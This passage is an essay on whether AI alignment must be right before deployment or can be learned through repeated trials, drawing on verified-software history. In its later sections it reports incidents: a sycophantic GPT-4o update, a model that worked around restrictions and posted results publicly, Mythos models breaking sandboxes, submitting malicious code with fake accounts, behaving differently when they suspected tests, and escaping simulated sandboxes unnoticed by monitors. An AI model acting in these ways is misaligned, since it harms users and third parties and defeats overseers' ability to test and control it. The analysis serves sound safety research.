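Safeguarded AI is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began the £59 million programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025), the original plan was to keep powerful AI contained in a secure facility, where it would produce narrower AI applications with mathematical guarantees. Each application would run behind a "gatekeeper", which would use a world model and safety specifications to keep other AI agents within safe limits.

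ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the needed abilities to arrive without the project. The programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Its new director, Nora Ammann, writes in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

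The programme now funds tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs, and it applies them first to cybersecurity. As evidence that this can work, Ammann cites the seL4 kernel, which withstood sustained attacks in an American military research programme. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts the 2026 call for cybersecurity projects at £20 million. Teams are to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each result. By early December 2026 ARIA had not announced which teams it would fund.

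ARIA has therefore moved most of its practical work from AI applications to conventional software, where specifications are easier to write. It still funds some research on neural networks. In one approach, researchers train a second network to find a certificate for a neural controller, such as a quantity that never rises above a safe limit, and a small trusted program checks the certificate. The drone's two-metre limit is a certificate of this kind that is simple enough to find by hand.

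The programme, due to end in late 2027, does not claim to have solved alignment. It relies on AI agents to do much of the work without trusting them blindly. Ammann lists how much they can help as an open question, since that "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". Proof checkers can catch an agent's invalid proofs, but people will also use these agents to draft the specifications and world models, and a checker can't detect what is missing from those.

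## The case that alignment must be right before deployment

Some of the best-known advocates of getting alignment right before deployment argue from what would happen if a very capable AI system turned out to be misaligned while it was running, and they do not ask for a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated it for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, came to a related view in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) by asking when the usual methods of engineering stop working.

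None of them sets the argument out in exactly this form, but together their texts give four steps:

1. Some failures of a sufficiently powerful AI would be unrecoverable.
2. Good behaviour by a weaker system, or by one that people can still stop, does not ensure good behaviour by a stronger one that they can't.
3. The first system able to cause an unrecoverable failure must therefore already be aligned.
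4. Developers must therefore base their confidence in that system on understanding it, since they can't find out by trying it.

### Failures that nobody can undo

Yudkowsky writes of a "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI so capable that it will kill everyone if it is misaligned. Such an AI might design a weapon and pay someone to assemble it, or break into enough computers to build a successor smarter than itself. He writes that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, people would work out which alignment ideas succeed. In his view, nearly all of the danger comes from having no retries.

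The software record can't show whether such failures are possible, because people survived every failure in it and later repaired most of the faults. It does contain a milder form of the problem, because patching a program doesn't always undo the harm. Anyone who recorded messages that hpke-rs encrypted with a repeated nonce can still try to read them after users update the library. But the damage is limited to those messages, and the users still control their software.

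Some researchers doubt that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be fatal. One thesis of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* is that humanity can survive one. A December 2025 Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, disagrees with much of the book. But in the discussion below his post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that AI models may one day be so deeply built into the world's infrastructure that they could cause human extinction if all of them suddenly turned malicious. He doubts that this would happen without many smaller failures first.

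### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares call the period in which an AI is too weak to kill everyone "Before" and the period in which it could "After". Developers have to align the system Before, and the alignment has to hold After, in conditions they could not test. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, they compare this to making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls a similar difficulty the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge his daughters before he gave up his power.

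Developers could test a weaker AI by tricking it into believing it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick is a different kind of system from one that would not, and that hearing about a weapon is different from having built one. With a good enough theory of how AI systems think, developers might design a test that puts the AI in the same state as a real opportunity would. But their confidence in the test would then depend on the theory, which nobody could have checked on an AI that had a real chance to take over.

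*AGI Ruin* adds that weaker systems may not have some of the problems. For example, a system has to be fairly capable before it can deceive its developers. Yudkowsky reasons that if deception appears at a typical point, about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after deception does. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all of them, produce them, and find repairs that still worked on the superintelligence.

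Wentworth starts from ordinary engineering, in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He looks for ways this loop can break, including some that don't involve a deceptive AI. In one example, an executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and they make the software fail silently. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards answers people rate highly, has the same effect because it also rewards mistakes the raters don't notice. Something similar happened in libcrux when a developer replaced an openly admitted proof with a false lemma, which removed a visible gap without improving the proof.

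The loop also fails when nobody thinks to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works, but he doesn't think to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and no test of the generator would prompt him to. In other cases the harm takes decades to appear, as it did with leaded petrol.

There are many cases of verified software and related code working well and later failing. Java's binary search failed only on very large arrays, and hpke-rs reused nonces only after billions of messages. But these cases show only that success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in another, which hardly anyone denies. One commenter on Barak's post points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The case for getting alignment right before deployment needs the stronger claim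 that alignment is unlikely to carry over to a new setting. The history of software can't support that claim, because the programs had no goals and couldn't behave differently when watched, as an AI model might if it recognised that it was being tested.

### What follows for the first capable system

Even if both premises are true, they don't quite imply that the first capable system must be aligned. A misaligned system might never try to take over, or might try and fail because people or other AI systems stopped it. *AGI Ruin* argues against these possibilities by claiming that a conflict with such a system could be over almost as soon as it began, and that several superintelligences would cooperate with one another but not with humanity. Readers who doubt those claims can accept the premises and still reject the conclusion.

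In another respect, the conclusion is too weak. As a second commenter on Barak's post argues, developers must succeed every time because they can't recover from a failure. If they align one superintelligence, they must also align the smarter one that follows a year later. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the chance of succeeding ten times in a row is about 35%.

The seL4 team could crash its prototypes as often as it liked, because a kernel under development has no users to harm. But a sufficiently capable AI might do harm even before deployment, for example by gaining access to the internet without permission. Yudkowsky therefore argues that developers must do their alignment training on systems too weak to be dangerous. If he is right, developers can safely iterate before release only on these weaker systems, whose good behaviour is least certain to carry over to more capable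 ones.

### Understanding without proof

According to *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares alignment to launching a space probe, running a nuclear reactor and securing a computer. Engineers can't test a probe in the conditions it will meet or bring it back for repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers occasionally succeed at such problems on the first attempt because they understand what they are doing and have strong theories that predict the result. They think AI researchers have no comparable understanding or theories.

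Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro, they don't require this understanding to take the form of a proof. Another page on their website answers the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* with "No." They believe that a proof of a superintelligence's good behaviour is probably impossible even in principle, because any proof is about a model of the world and the model may be wrong. Their example is the row-hammer attack on computer memory. In *Resources for Chapter 10*, also on the site, they define the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe". In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that did one great task, provided it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

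MIRI once gave proof a larger role. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), an article on its website, described weaknesses that also turned up in verified software. Formal requirements can leave out something an attacker can do, and the proof itself can contain a mistake. For example, a digital signature scheme published in 2007 had a four-page security proof, but two years later other researchers showed that it was easy to break. Yet the article says of an AI designed to be safe for humanity, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

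That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 position, though part of the difference may be in what the proof was meant to cover. MIRI explained that Yudkowsky had probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, which would increase confidence in the AI without proving how it would behave in the world. MIRI also suggested that developers might be able to limit the proofs to a top layer that controls the rest of the system.

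Proof engineers removed many errors before release, which is the most encouraging part of the software record for anyone who hopes to rely on understanding a system before deploying it. The seL4 proof ruled out whole classes of error and exposed many bugs that earlier use of the code had missed.

The errors that survived are less encouraging. Many lay in unquestioned or unchecked assumptions, such as that a network delivers each packet only once or that everyone in a protocol is honest. More proofs from the same assumptions would not have revealed these errors, but contact with real systems often did, as when the verified seL4 kernel crashed on its first build with CompCert.

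Researchers found some of these errors without waiting for an accident in use. Fonseca and colleagues provoked failures on purpose, and Lowe found the attack on Needham–Schroeder by analysing a model. The record therefore doesn't refute the idea that people can understand a system before it is used, but it does count against relying on its builders' understanding, because they hold the mistaken assumptions built into it.

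### A calculation with invented numbers

The benefit of removing most flaws depends on how many remain and how harmful they are. Nobody knows either figure for a future AI system, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that every remaining flaw eventually causes a failure, and that each failure has a 5% chance, independent of the others, of being unrecoverable. With n flaws, the chance of avoiding an unrecoverable failure is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.6% for 100 flaws and 81% for four.

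An imperfect method that removes 96 of 100 flaws therefore turns almost certain disaster into probable survival. Most of the gain comes near the end. Removing the first 50 flaws raises the chance of survival to only about 8%, and the chance doesn't pass one half until 13 flaws are left.

The calculation also treats the four surviving flaws as no worse than the ones that were easy to remove. They could be much worse if they lie in assumptions that everything else depends on. If each of the 96 removable flaws has a 1% chance of being unrecoverable and each of the four survivors has a 50% chance, removing the 96 raises the chance of escape from 2.4% to only about 6%.

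#### Correlated flaws

Multiplying the risks as if they were independent can make a pessimistic forecast look far more certain than the evidence allows. Suppose people consider two cases equally likely. In the first, every flaw is certain to be recoverable, and in the second, each flaw has a 10% chance of being unrecoverable. The chance for any single flaw is still 5%, but the flaws are now correlated. The chance that all of them are recoverable is 83% with four flaws and 50% with 100. Almost all of that 50% is the chance that the first case is true.

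Relying on several safeguards at once is less safe when their failures are correlated, because a single cause may defeat all of them. *AGI Ruin* predicts such a failure, in which a rapid gain in capability may break many of the conditions alignment depends on at about the same time.

In a 2005 mailing-list comment quoted in MIRI's article, Yudkowsky observed that if the logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. If each step of an informal argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, ten steps would all be right 99% of the time, but ten thousand would all be right only about once in 22,000 times. A machine-checked proof doesn't accumulate risk this way, but all its steps depend on the same checker, so a fault there can let a false proof through, as happened with the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

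#### An adversary

Many flaws in ordinary software never cause trouble because the circumstances that would trigger them never arise. Suppose each possible flaw has an independent 5% chance of being present and, if present, a one-in-ten chance of ever causing a failure. A system with 100 possible flaws then has a 61% chance of never failing, and a system with four has a 98% chance. If an adversary finds and triggers every flaw that is present, those chances fall to 0.6% and 81%.

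Adversaries can also combine flaws that would do less harm separately, as Kumar's proof combined a bug in Lean with an unrelated one in nanoda. Reducing a hundred flaws to four reduces the number of pairs from 4,950 to six, so removing flaws before release helps even more against an adversary that can combine them. Yudkowsky worries about the case where the AI itself is the adversary.

### The objection from gradual growth

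Several reviewers of the book object that AI will become more capable gradually, so there will be no single first try. Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, that if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, people will have "more than one shot at the goal". *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post that collects such objections, quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who expects people to align a system slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next, more capable one, and so on.

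The same post quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who thinks Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that alignment has to be right on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts only the first claim. *AGI Ruin* itself says researchers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, so the disagreement is about how much that information is worth.

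Barak writes that in reality there would be a long series of Bobs, who would start as interns, rise to manage teams, and perhaps run a town and then a province. For the disaster to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. With many copies of each model, and models from several companies, some would probably be caught. Barak accepts that the story could still end badly, but he expects that people would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

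*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that the book's argument does not depend on a sudden jump, and that the book deliberately describes a disaster involving AIs that can't improve themselves much. Collier conceded that her wording had been too extreme, but maintained that the story still needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous system and earlier ones. She added that she was claiming only that gradual progress might make everything fine, and that the book should have dealt with that possibility.

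Yudkowsky replies to Barak that even if failures progress smoothly from ones people can learn from to ones that kill them, alignment must still carry over from the first to the second. Another participant in that discussion describes how smooth growth could lead to a sudden change. Suppose an AI's own estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it acts only when the estimate reaches 23%. Its developers would see 22 days of good behaviour, and the last of those days would look the same as the first.

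The binary-search bug behaved in much this way. It caused no smaller failures beforehand as arrays grew, because a sum either fits into 32 bits or does not. Other faults, such as those that affected HACL* on a few unusual machines, gave more warning. So whether gradual growth produces warnings depends on the kind of flaw. Barak replies that the 23% example describes an AI that cares only about taking over. An AI with several covert aims would probably reveal some of them earlier.

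Warnings help only if people interpret them correctly. An AI is scheming when it covertly pursues its own goals. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming expects observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero as companies train against whatever they detect. This would look like progress even if the underlying problem remained.

In the invented example, suppose that 90 of the 100 flaws cause failures while AI is weak, when each failure has a 0.1% chance of being unrecoverable, and that the other ten cause failures later, when the chance is 5%. The chance of avoiding an unrecoverable failure is then 55% instead of 0.6%. If 50 flaws appear late, it is only 7%. Gradual growth therefore helps much more if nearly all the important flaws appear early than if only half do.

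Continuous growth can also leave little time to react. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. It would reach about 24 after five years, 73 after six and 219 after seven. The growth rate never changes, but the AI passes through most of the human range between two annual measurements. *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, takes a position between the two camps. It expects descendants of current methods to work mostly well on systems of about human level, but warns that vastly superhuman systems could follow in less than a year. MacAskill's chain of helpers would have to align several generations in that time.

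### A standard that engineers have not met

Another objection is that no engineer achieves what the argument requires. A participant in the discussion of *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* points out that nobody talks about solving car safety once and for all, like a mathematical problem. Engineers make cars steadily safer, and the participant says that "good enough alignment is good enough".

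A reply in that discussion recalls the space shuttle Challenger. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. A seal either holds back the hot gas or lets it through, so engineers who had improved the rest of the shuttle step by step could still lose the whole shuttle. The example shows that safety can fail abruptly, but it doesn't show that alignment must fail that way. Yudkowsky asks for much less than perfection. He and Soares admit that their standard is unfair and that engineers in almost any field would find it unfamiliar. They say that people sometimes have no way to test in the environment that counts.

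Verified software has come closer to this standard than most engineering, but only for narrow properties. Although seL4's verified code has no known violation of its specification, the kernel had a critical flaw outside the proof. Its team also had a short specification and experience with similar kernels, which developers of the first superintelligence would lack. The objectors are therefore right that even the most carefully proved systems in the record needed repairs after release.

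If an unrecoverable failure is likely and developers can't rule it out in advance, the lack of a precedent is a reason not to build the system rather than a reason to drop the standard. People who reject those premises will see this advice as an expensive delay.

Wentworth argues more modestly that if trial and error works for alignment, humanity will probably survive anyway, so researchers who want to improve humanity's chances should concentrate on cases where it fails. This advice about where to direct effort doesn't show that such cases are likely, and he doesn't consider how hard they are. Most technical fields have advanced by trial and error, so research without it may achieve less for the same effort.

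Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers should stop advancing towards superintelligence. They do not expect regulators to recognise when a theory has become good enough to proceed. In a story on their website, aliens offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star and threaten to destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists then discover Newtonian mechanics, which makes accurate predictions in one field after another but breaks down near the speed of light. Almost the only sign of this is a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury, and a regulator would have to refuse permission for the delivery because of it.

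## The case that alignment must be learned from repeated trials

Many people who take Yudkowsky's warning seriously still think developers can learn to align AI only by building systems, watching them fail and correcting them. Paul Christiano accepts more of the warning than most, including the idea of a first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, he also agrees that powerful AI could irreversibly take control from humanity.

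But Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot before the critical try, partly by building and studying small-scale versions of alignment failures. Yudkowsky argued that many problems will appear only once an AI can deceive its developers. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception itself in advance. Solving it would let them see the remaining problems, which hardly matter if deception goes unsolved, because deception alone would be fatal.

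He also doubts that an AI could lie in wait, because developers keep training systems to do impressive things, and this training would weed out a system that hid its abilities. By the time an AI could design a dangerous technology, people would have seen an AI do something slightly less impressive. But this argument works better for hidden abilities than for hidden aims, since a system could display all its skill without revealing its aims. Christiano grants that beyond some level of capability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training, because behaving well preserves their influence.

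He also doesn't think trial and error will be enough. People often settle disputes about methods by "having our failures thrown in our face", but companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He therefore wants a plan that looks workable on paper, although he thinks no current plan is likely to succeed without a lot of revision.

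### The companies' positions

OpenAI puts more weight on learning from release. In its early 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to practise was to treat weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld its model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this iterative deployment and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

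The company argues, in part, that nobody can turn all human values into explicit rules, because many depend on context and culture. It also doesn't believe that theory alone can predict every problem. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, however, the company might test the model in a secure setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. It concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

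Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the statement tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In a verification project, the burden of proof falls on the people who want to ship the code, but the policy Brundage describes puts it on the people who want to hold a model back. They would have to produce their evidence before the trials that might supply it.

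Anthropic also favours experiment. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that methods for finding and fixing safety problems are very hard to plan in advance and need repeated revision. It adds that researchers need the most capable models for this work, because some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. But it also describes a pessimistic scenario in which safety is essentially unsolvable, and warns that this might look like an optimistic scenario until very powerful systems exist. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same point with their story about Bob.

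Anthropic has since revised both its policy and its estimate of the risk. In 2023 it promised to stop training, and not to deploy a system, if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. The technology news site Futurism reports that the company dropped this promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, though readers could easily have thought it was binding.

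Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. A company that learns from failures ought to do this. But the change also means that the earlier rating was too confident, and Anthropic found this out only after the failures.

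The argument behind these positions has three premises: nobody can write the full specification in advance, failures in tests or in use reveal what it left out, and people can see those failures, correct them and learn from them in time. The history of verified software supports the first premise, since even expert teams left out requirements as basic as handling a repeated request only once. But researchers found that omission by deliberately breaking the program, so an incomplete specification doesn't by itself show that developers must learn from public release.

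### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

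OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". Brundage's worry fits this decision fairly well, because the testers had a suspicion and the company wanted firmer evidence before it would delay a release.

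The release exposed sycophancy that the tests had not covered, and OpenAI corrected it within a week. But the case doesn't show that this property could be specified only after release. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The release process had no test for it, and OpenAI added one afterwards. The failure resembles the unchecked proofs in libcrux, where the project had the means to find an error but had not used them.

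OpenAI learned from use that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which it would have had trouble discovering otherwise. This change made it more dangerous for a model to agree with everything, much as the binary-search bug became more dangerous when people began searching larger arrays.

Users' reactions were a poor guide in this case, because people often enjoy being agreed with. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped cause the fault, and the favourable trial helped get the faulty version released. Wentworth's worry about rewarding mistakes that raters don't notice applies here, although OpenAI also used feedback from users to recognise the problem after release. Restoring the old version fixed the model but couldn't undo what people had already done on the faulty version's advice.

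### A trial inside the company

A later case, from before public release, supports the argument better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI let some of its staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. On one task it published its results on a public website, although it was instructed to report them only inside the company.

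OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour because they covered shorter tasks. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can interrupt it, before restoring limited access. Several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards, and it reports that models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in use.

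People saw a failure, learned from it and reduced it, as the argument predicts. But several weeks is a short time, and OpenAI was assessing its own work. It tested the new safeguards by repeating a small number of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged whatever they missed to be of low severity. The developers of a proof checker can rerun an old false proof after a repair, but a model may act differently when it repeats a task, so OpenAI can only estimate how often its model would misbehave again.

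The public posting also had a lasting effect. It was an entry in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI withdrew it quickly, but other participants had already seen the technique, and six later record entries cite it. The spread of a better training technique is not a problem, but withdrawing the post would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a password or a dangerous design.

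### From 39% to 3.1%

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards against misuse. Before the release, Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure for Mythos 5, a model from earlier that year, was 39%.

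A fall that large could mean Anthropic saw a failure and corrected it. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, and Anthropic admits this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The model's recognition of tests could in principle explain the whole fall. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 still broke the rules in 39% of the scenarios it took to be real and in none that it took to be tests. If it recognised 92% of the scenarios as tests, it would score 3.1% with no change in its underlying tendency.

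Other measurements make such an extreme explanation less likely. Anthropic had investigators examine the model's internal states during its behavioural audits, a separate set of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they judged awareness of being tested to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. If the share had been the same in the sandbox tests and nothing else had changed, the rate of rule-breaking would have fallen only to about 22%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a share of 36% and also did well in the sandbox tests, with a rule-breaking rate of 3.3%. This suggests that better training caused much of the improvement. The comparison is rough, however, because models may recognise a weakened sandbox as a test more easily than the situations in the audits.

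#### When a model thinks nobody is real

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of several models and deliberately gave them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

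*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that reasons this way in a sandbox test might break rules there that it would keep in ordinary use, so 39% may overstate how badly Mythos 5 would have behaved outside the tests. But this is a weak defence of the model, because it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

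Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether training or awareness of being evaluated explained the improvement. Training and awareness probably both contributed to the fall from 39% to 3.1%, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested but gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed its behaviour, or even in which direction.

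Researchers with access to a model's internal workings could help separate the two explanations by looking for the signal that represents "this is a test", suppressing it, and running the test again. If Mythos 5.2 still broke the rules in about 3% of scenarios, the low rate would be due mostly to training. If the rate rose towards 39%, the model had been behaving better because it recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, notes that evaluators have used this method on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and argues that outside evaluators need the access to do it themselves. The experiment would not account for any signal that the researchers had failed to find.

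### What clean results are worth

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and could raise it every time and still act the same way. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But the people running a test can't tell from good behaviour alone whether the model would have behaved well if it hadn't suspected a test.

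A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model would seriously misbehave in real use, and that such a model would be caught in half of all tests if it never suspected it was being tested. Ten clean tests would then reduce the 10% to about 0.01%. Now suppose the model suspects a test 96% of the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does. It would be caught in only 2% of tests, and ten clean tests would reduce the 10% only to about 8%. A hundred would reduce it to 1.5%, but only if the tests were independent, which they wouldn't be if the model could recognise every test of a particular kind.

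The premise that people can see failures therefore holds better when a model misbehaves in a test than when it behaves well. People can still learn from misbehaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. But if a model often suspects that it is being tested, evaluators learn much less from its good behaviour than they seem to.

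Anthropic anticipated this in 2023, when it wrote that a model passing even very hard tests might be evidence of either a very optimistic situation or one of the most pessimistic. It hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, would eventually distinguish the two. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, still lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) now examines both the behaviour being tested and whether models can tell the test from real use.

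No fault in the software record was hidden because a program behaved better when it was being tested. CompCert behaved the same whether or not Csmith was testing it, so a long run without failures was evidence of how it would handle the programs that Csmith could generate.

### Watching models in use

If models can recognise tests too easily, developers could rely more on how the models behave in use. A model that behaves well only when a task looks like a test should eventually misbehave in a real one, and a monitor, often another AI model, could catch it. This is the best reason for trials outside the laboratory, but it holds only if the monitor can detect what the model is doing.

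*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that monitoring AI models is getting harder, in some respects faster than AISI had expected. Monitors often read the reasoning a model writes as it works, so they have less to read when a model needs to write less. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to a summary of some of the results on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The limit for earlier models had been about six minutes.

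In another experiment, researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of the runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The experiment used a version of the model without its usual safeguards and tested what it can do when asked, not what it tends to do. The monitor also caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

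People can also miss a failure that nobody has hidden. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in transcripts that the first search had overlooked. It then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

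Because Anthropic had kept the records, it could still learn from the January incident seven months later and notify everyone affected, but by then it had released several more models. That delay is tolerable as long as failures don't become more serious. If models become much more capable in seven months, the lesson may come too late to prevent a worse failure in a newer model.

### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

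A company can learn from releasing a model only if it is willing to release it. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve this, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

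Mills doesn't name the sources, and outsiders can't examine the tests, but the companies didn't dismiss the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

That answer weakens the idea that a company can always fall back on private trials. Mills writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents. Internal use also means fewer people can look for faults. Someone outside Cryspen found the errors in libcrux's specification because its files were public, and someone outside the Lean project found the Collatz bug. If a company keeps its most capable models to itself, most outsiders will never see them.

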